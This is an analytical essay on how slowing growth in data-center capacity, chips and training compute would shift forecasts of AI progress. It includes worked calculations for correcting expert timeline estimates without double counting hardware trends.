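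SemiAnalysis has the better evidence. It lists 40 campuses, totaling more than 24 gigawatts, that are in an advanced stage of construction and due in 2027. Most are more than half finished. Gerstner would be right only if nearly all of the several hundred other sites, or many of these 40, were delayed past 2027. Customers have also signed just under $1 trillion of binding leases in 2026.

SemiAnalysis sells the database behind its forecast, however, and outsiders can't check most of it. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price, 50 gigawatts would cost about $2 trillion, well above the roughly $1 trillion that Epoch AI projects for the largest technology companies. Both forecasts can be right only if other developers pay for much of the construction or much of the spending falls in other years.

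The disagreement matters less for AI dates than it might seem. Total capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so it doubles about every seven months. Halving the additions for a single year would delay capacity growth by less than seven months, because the existing data centers keep running.

Longer construction times could matter more. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Second and Ho, 2025) calls this a heavily underappreciated factor in AI timelines. A company can rent a few thousand chips at short notice, but a campus of several gigawatts needs land, permits and a grid connection years in advance. The company has to commit the money before it knows how well its next model will sell, and each campus puts more money at risk than the last.

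Leading developers also can't keep increasing their share of the industry's chips indefinitely. The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that the leading company's compute would grow 40-fold by December 2027. Growth in the world's stock of compute accounted for only a factor of about ten, and most of the rest came from the company's larger share of that stock. OpenAI and Anthropic together already had 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would be using half of the world's AI compute by early 2028.

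Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Epoch AI estimates that their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach nine months around 2027. A developer planning a longer run would do better to start later and use better chips and methods. In a 2025 conversation, Epoch AI researchers Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman estimated that training compute would grow 2.5- to 3-fold a year, instead of fivefold, once runs stopped getting longer. They still expected a run of 10^29 FLOP by 2030. That is 200 times Grok 4's total and requires growth of about 2.6-fold a year, which is within their estimated range.

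### Chips and memory

If developers do complete 50 gigawatts of data centers in 2027, they may struggle to get enough chips to fill them. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processor chips could become the tightest constraint in 2027 or 2028.

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, prompted a reply that forecasts compute from the supply of chips instead of from budgets:

training compute = computing speed per area of chip × area produced × share of chips in the run × training time

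The reply's forecast for the next three years was annual growth of 1.35-fold in speed per area, 1.65-fold in production and 1.5-fold in the share, or about 3.3-fold in total. Part of this growth can happen only once. AI was using 5 to 10 percent of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, so it could take over capacity from phones and other products. When there is no more capacity to take over, production can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. The reply's long-run estimate was growth of 1.3-fold a year in production and 1.2-fold in speed, or about 1.56-fold in total.

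Shulman pointed out that chips would keep getting cheaper for a while even if their designs stopped improving, because manufacturers could make the same chip for many years and spread the cost of development and factories over far more units. He thought this might cut the cost of computation by another factor of ten, until electricity became the main expense. This one-time gain would equal almost six years of progress at the recent rate of 1.49-fold improvement in price-performance a year.

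### Forecasts of the slowdown

Nesov estimated the cost of the computing systems that train the largest models, including their buildings. A leading system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and would cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. At the same pace it would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought probably impossible unless AI had become far more useful by then. Once budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance improved, which Nesov put at 1.4-fold a year, down from 3.55-fold. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years. In later discussion Nesov allowed for budgets that grow about 10 percent a year, which raises the growth of compute to about 1.55-fold a year and shortens the 22 years by five.

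Eli Lifland used the same long-run figure in his notes of May 2025. He expected training compute to grow 4.5-fold a year through 2027, then slow between 2028 and 2031 to 1.55-fold a year. The table shows how this slowdown affects dates, assuming that the growth rate falls in four equal steps on a log scale.

| Growth in training compute after 2026 | Date at a steady 4.5× a year | Date with the slowdown | Delay |
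|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | end of 2028 | April 2029 | 3 months |
| 91-fold | end of 2029 | March 2031 | 1.2 years |
| 410-fold | end of 2030 | August 2034 | 3.6 years |
| 1,850-fold | end of 2031 | January 2038 | 6.1 years |

The slowdown in compute delays AI by three months if the original forecast was 2028, but by six years if it was 2031. A forecaster who expects AI in 2028 can therefore almost ignore the slowdown, while one who expects it in the 2030s has to estimate how severe it will be.

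These forecasts are more than a year old, and spending has held up since. At $41 billion a gigawatt, Nesov's $140 billion system would be a campus of about 3.4 gigawatts. That is more than twice the combined capacity of the five data centers in Anthropic's deal, but it no longer seems unrealistic. The slowdown could therefore start somewhat later than 2028, which would shorten every delay in the table.

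AI progress would also take time to slow after growth in compute did. In another reply to Nesov, a commenter pointed out that developers need a while to learn how to use much larger training runs, and that existing chips can support new research for some time. The commenter expected that if growth in compute slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would not become obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032.

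### What slower compute would do to time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* offers a way of turning any path for compute into dates. It assumes that an AI's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, and that algorithms improve as developers run experiments, which also take compute. If training and experiments keep their shares of the total, then:

growth of time horizon = *b* × (1 + *r*) × growth of compute

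Here *b* is how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute, and *r* is how much algorithms improve for each unit of growth in compute. All growth rates are logarithmic. Slower growth in compute therefore slows the growth of both training runs and the stock of better methods.

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which suggests that *b* and *r* are constant. If so, when compute doubles half as often, time horizons do too. If compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, it would double once a year instead of twice, and time horizons would double every 14 months instead of every seven. At Lifland's rate of 1.55-fold a year, time horizons would double about every two years.

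Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested part of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family use the same methods but different amounts of compute. On a log scale, time horizons rose with compute in nearly a straight line, with similar slopes in both families. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation, or 95 percent after an adjustment for how far each model was from the most efficient balance of size and training data. But the line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

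In the model, AI can do month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, because OpenAI's projected spending stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. The stricter standard takes longer to reach, so more of the progress towards it falls in the slow years, as in the table above. OpenAI also has reason to show investors ambitious plans, and if it spends less than it projected, the delays will be longer.

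Measurements from 2026 can test only the first part of this forecast. For the trend to reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) during 2029, with a doubling every seven months, the time horizon should be roughly 5 to 16 hours at the end of 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of June 2026, the best AI had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at 80 percent reliability. Its time horizon at 50 percent was longer, so the result is compatible with the trend but doesn't confirm it. Even an exact figure for December 2026 would be little help in detecting the slowdown, because the paths with and without it barely differ before 2028.

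### Whether AI researchers could make up for missing chips

The main version of the time-horizon model leaves out researchers, so it doesn't account for the possibility that AI will take over the research, which is the main reason to expect fast progress after compute growth slows.

Shulman argued that software would come first because a new chip design takes months to produce and improves only the chips made afterwards, whereas a better algorithm can run at once on every chip a company already has. If the algorithm makes AI twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Shulman guessed that each doubling of efficiency might take 25 to 35 percent more work than the one before. At 30 percent, with AI doing all the work, twice as many researchers would finish the next doubling in 65 percent of the time. If one doubling took eight months, the next would take about five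 and the one after that about three and a half, and the doublings would keep getting faster until software approached its limits.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the same feedback loop and calls limited compute the best objection to it. Twice as many researchers can't run twice as many experiments on the same chips. How much this matters depends on how important researchers are relative to compute. With the time-horizon model's weights of 0.67 for researchers and 0.33 for compute, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.67, or 1.6, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 82 percent as long as the one before. Progress still accelerates, but less than it would if compute weren't a limit. If researchers had a weight below about 0.38, each doubling would take longer than the last, and progress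 would slow down.

Under the same weights, if compute growth fell from fourfold to 1.55-fold a year, the research workforce, human and AI together, would have to grow about 11-fold a year to keep effective compute growing at its old rate. OpenAI's staff, by comparison, has grown 1.6-fold. The number of AI workers could grow 11-fold a year for a time, but they would compete with experiments and paying customers for chips. The formula also assumes, favorably for labor, that enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. That assumption fails if some discoveries require experiments of a minimum size.

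Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its AI, Claude, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If people spent no time on that 26 percent, they could finish the rest in 74 percent of the time, equivalent to a 1.35-fold increase in research labor. With a weight of 0.67 for labor, research would speed up by about 22 percent. That is far too little to replace the growth in chips, but Claude's share of the work has risen quickly and may soon exceed 26 percent.

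The latest forecasts from the group behind AI 2027 depend on this continuing. The group revises its dates several times a year, and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, said the revisions would move them both earlier and later. Several of its November 2026 dates for AI that can replace a company's AI researchers fall by mid-2028. On Lifland's path, compute growth has hardly slowed by then, so allowing for a slowdown barely changes those dates. A slowdown matters more if the dates turn out to be too early. Scott Alexander, who worked on AI 2027, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that compute shortages might take effect only after AI reaches human level, and would then delay superhuman AI.

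Epoch AI's Sevilla and Edelman expected growth in compute to slow while AI progressed quickly. One of them said it wouldn't be very surprising if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, within five years. In November 2026, little more than a year later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. This is a reason not to assume that AI's abilities will rise only as fast as training compute, though one proof doesn't show that AI can run a research program.

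If a forecaster is unsure whether AI can take over research, their likely dates will fall into two clusters. For example, a target that would otherwise need 1,850 times the training compute of 2026 could arrive before the end of 2031 with much less compute if AI speeds up research enough. If it doesn't, Lifland's path puts the target in 2038. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely might give a median of about 2034, even though arrival in that year isn't especially likely in either case. Stating both dates and their probabilities is more informative than giving the median, and shows which estimate to revise after news about chips or automated research.

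## Correcting an estimate without counting hardware twice

Before changing someone's AI date because of hardware, a forecaster needs to know what the date already includes. Five questions bring out most of it:

1. How fast does the forecast assume compute will grow, and does that mean price-performance, training compute or effective compute?
2. Which years gave the expert a sense of how fast AI improves?
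3. If the date comes from a trend in AI's abilities, how fast was compute growing while that trend formed?
4. What does the expert expect to happen to algorithmic progress if compute grows more slowly?
5. When will compute growth slow, and to what rate?

An expert with an explicit model can usually answer all five questions. Someone who named a year by judgement may never have thought about compute growth, in which case there is no assumed rate to replace. A forecaster can still offer a different date, but as a new estimate rather than a correction of the old one.

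The choice of which years of data to extrapolate can matter as much as anything about hardware. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) extended METR's time-horizon trend to estimate when AI could complete month-long software tasks. Their central estimate was mid-2029 using data from 2019 to 2025, but around 2027 using only data from 2024 and 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, shows a similar acceleration. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

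There is no sign that training compute began growing faster at the same time, so a forecaster who switches to the steeper line shouldn't describe the change as a correction for hardware. Kwa and colleagues suggest that developers may have got a one-time boost from training models to carry out long sequences of actions, in which case the steeper trend won't last.

### What a capability trend already includes

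Between GPT-2 in 2019 and early 2025, the compute used to train the most impressive language models rose at least 10,000-fold, while time horizons doubled about every seven months. Anyone who extends the time-horizon trend therefore assumes that compute will keep growing at a similar pace, even though the calculation doesn't include compute.

Kwa and colleagues use the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching 167 hours, a month of full-time work, would take about eight more doublings, or 56 months at seven months each. Suppose a forecaster reads that compute is growing fourfold a year and wants to adjust the estimate for it. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, quadrupling training compute makes the time horizon about 1.9 times as long. The forecaster multiplies the trend's 3.3-fold annual growth by 1.9, gets 6.2-fold, and shortens the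 estimate to 37 months.

All 19 months of that correction are double counting. Compute was already growing about fourfold a year when METR measured the trend. The proper adjustment depends only on how future growth differs from past growth:

corrected wait = wait on the trend × ln(past compute growth) ÷ ln(future compute growth)

If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the two logarithms cancel and the wait stays at 56 months. At fivefold growth the wait falls to 48 months, and at twofold growth it rises to 112. The formula assumes that algorithms slow down along with compute. The same paper includes a version in which AI companies keep hiring at their usual pace. In that version, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of the 50 percent the formula gives, so the formula is a fair approximation.

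An error in the starting point matters much less than an error in the doubling time. If o1's true time horizon were half the estimate, AI would need one more doubling, which Kwa and colleagues estimate would take 0.6 years. If doublings took twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project avoids the problem by plotting time horizons against the logarithm of effective compute instead of calendar date. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), he said he expects growth in both compute and research staff to slow within a few years if AI hasn't automated much work by then. Slower growth would delay AI's progress along the line on his graph without changing the line itself.

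If compute grew faster in the past than an expert realized, that is no reason to move the expert's estimate earlier either. Suppose an expert thinks AI has covered a third of the distance to some goal in six years, and believes that compute tripled every year. By that reckoning, the first third took 2.9 orders of magnitude of compute growth, and the rest needs 5.7 more. If compute instead grew fivefold a year, the first third took 4.2 orders of magnitude, and the rest needs 8.4 more. In both cases, the rest takes 12 years if compute keeps growing at the same rate as before.

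The expert has, however, learned that progress takes more compute than it seemed to, which is a reason to expect slower progress if growth in compute is about to slow. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* draws this conclusion from OpenAI's 2018 finding about growth in the compute used for training runs. It compares AI with drug research, where companies have had to spend exponentially more to keep discovering new drugs at a steady rate.

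### A worked correction

For illustration, say a goal is 10 orders of magnitude of effective compute away. An expert who assumes that effective compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude (about threefold) a year expects the goal to be reached in 20 years.

At recent rates, training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become about three times as efficient:

log₁₀(5) + log₁₀(3) = 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 orders of magnitude a year

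10 ÷ 1.18 = 8.5 years

This brings the date forward by more than 11 years, but only if growth continues at full speed throughout. If the cost of the largest training run rose 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, it would reach about $21 trillion after 8.5 years.

Suppose instead that growth in training compute falls to 1.55-fold a year after three years. By then effective compute has risen by 3 × 1.18 = 3.5 orders of magnitude, which leaves 6.5. From that point, compute contributes only log₁₀(1.55) = 0.19 a year. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year:

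0.19 + 0.48 = 0.67 orders of magnitude a year

3 + 6.5 ÷ 0.67 = about 13 years

But algorithms may slow in proportion to compute. Compute now grows at 0.19 ÷ 0.70 = 27 percent of its old rate, so algorithms contribute 27 percent of 0.48, or 0.13 a year:

0.19 + 0.13 = 0.32 orders of magnitude a year

3 + 6.5 ÷ 0.32 = about 23 years

The expert's growth rate was less than half the current one, yet the date may be about right. The expert's estimate of 20 years is seven years too long if algorithmic progress keeps its pace, but three years too short if it slows along with compute growth. In theCASE of a slowdown, effective compute grows by an average of 0.43 orders of magnitude a year, close to the expert's 0.5, because a long slow period follows the fast start. The expert may not have foreseen any slowdown and may have made two errors that nearly cancel. Correcting only the current growth rate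 would, in this case, move the date from three years too early to almost 15 years too early.

The actual slowdown in algorithmic progress could easily lie between these cases. The version of the time-horizon paper's model that includes research staff gives them about twice the weight of experimental compute. If staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year after compute growth slowed, algorithmic progress would slow by a little under half, and the wait would be about 17 years.

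AI could also do more of the research itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for AI progress to keep accelerating without more compute or staff. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9 percent since coding agents launched, though they think it has been rising. At 9 percent, a slowdown in compute would also slow progress in algorithms, which makes the 13-year result look optimistic. If the figure passes 15 percent, even 13 years could be too long.

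The timing of the slowdown matters most when algorithmic progress depends on compute. Each extra year of fast compute growth then shortens the wait by 2.7 years, compared with about nine months if algorithms improve at the same pace regardless of compute.

### Signs of a bad correction

Several common mistakes are easy to spot once a forecaster writes out the calculation. Their effects on the 8.5-year result vary widely:

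- **Stale price data.** At recent rates, prices from three years ago understate what a dollar buys by a factor of 3.3. If the forecaster uses them to estimate today's compute, the wait becomes about five months too long.
- **Chip improvement in place of total compute.** Using the 1.49-fold growth in price-performance instead of the fivefold growth in training compute gives 15 years. Adding it to the fivefold growth, which already includes it, gives 7.4 years.
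- **Algorithmic gains credited twice.** Effective compute grows 15-fold a year with algorithms included. Multiplying by three again gives six years.
- **One growth rate held for decades.** Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, estimate that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. On the trend they extend, an AI company would have a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.
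- **A distance to the goal with no uncertainty.** This can change the result by decades.

It can be hard to notice when a complicated model attributes too much progress to algorithms. The AI Futures Project's original model for AI 2027 assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast from then on. But each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so researchers who stay twice as productive can't keep software improving at twice the old rate. Lifland told AXRP that this mistake had made the model's forecasts too early.

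The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) shows how much each change to its model that December affected the forecast. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a "superhuman coder" (an AI that far outperforms a company's whole programming staff) moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of the delay came from giving AI a smaller effect on research before that point. Slower expected growth in compute and staff added about one year, modeling experimental compute added about another, and updates to other settings added the last. Attributing the whole five-year delay to hardware would therefore greatly overestimate its effect. The group's forecasts have since moved earlier again.

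### Repeating the example with other distances

The table repeats the calculation for goals that are 5 and 15 orders of magnitude away. In the last two columns, compute growth slows after three years.

| Distance (orders of magnitude) | Expert's rate | Recent rates throughout | Compute slows, algorithms keep pace | Compute and algorithms both slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 years | 4.3 years | 5.2 years | 7.6 years |
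| 10 | 20 years | 8.5 years | 13 years | 23 years |
| 15 | 30 years | 13 years | 20 years | 39 years |

The expert's date is too late for the nearest goal in every case, but nine years too early for the furthest if algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth. The expert's date matches the corrected one when the goal is about seven orders of magnitude away, so a forecaster who doesn't know whether it is 5 or 10 orders of magnitude away can't tell whether to move the date earlier or later.

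When growth in both inputs slows, tripling the distance to the goal makes the wait five times as long, because nearly all of the extra distance is covered in the slow years. Fast growth at recent rates is also more believable for a nearby goal, because reaching it at those rates would require a training run costing about $100 billion, compared with $21 trillion for the goal 10 orders of magnitude away.

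Real estimates of the distance are at least this uncertain. The AI Futures Project's time-horizon method includes a parameter for how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. METR (2026) notes that changing this parameter can move the predicted arrival of an Automated Coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to estimate it. Lifland set it partly by intuition, reasoning that AI would need fewer new skills to go from 100-year to 500-year tasks than from one-minute to five-minute tasks.

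Forecasters can include this uncertainty in the calculation by giving each distance a probability. If 5, 10 and 15 orders of magnitude are equally likely and both inputs slow, there is a one-in-three chance of reaching the goal within eight years and a one-in-three chance that it takes nearly 40. The median is 23 years, close to the expert's original 20.
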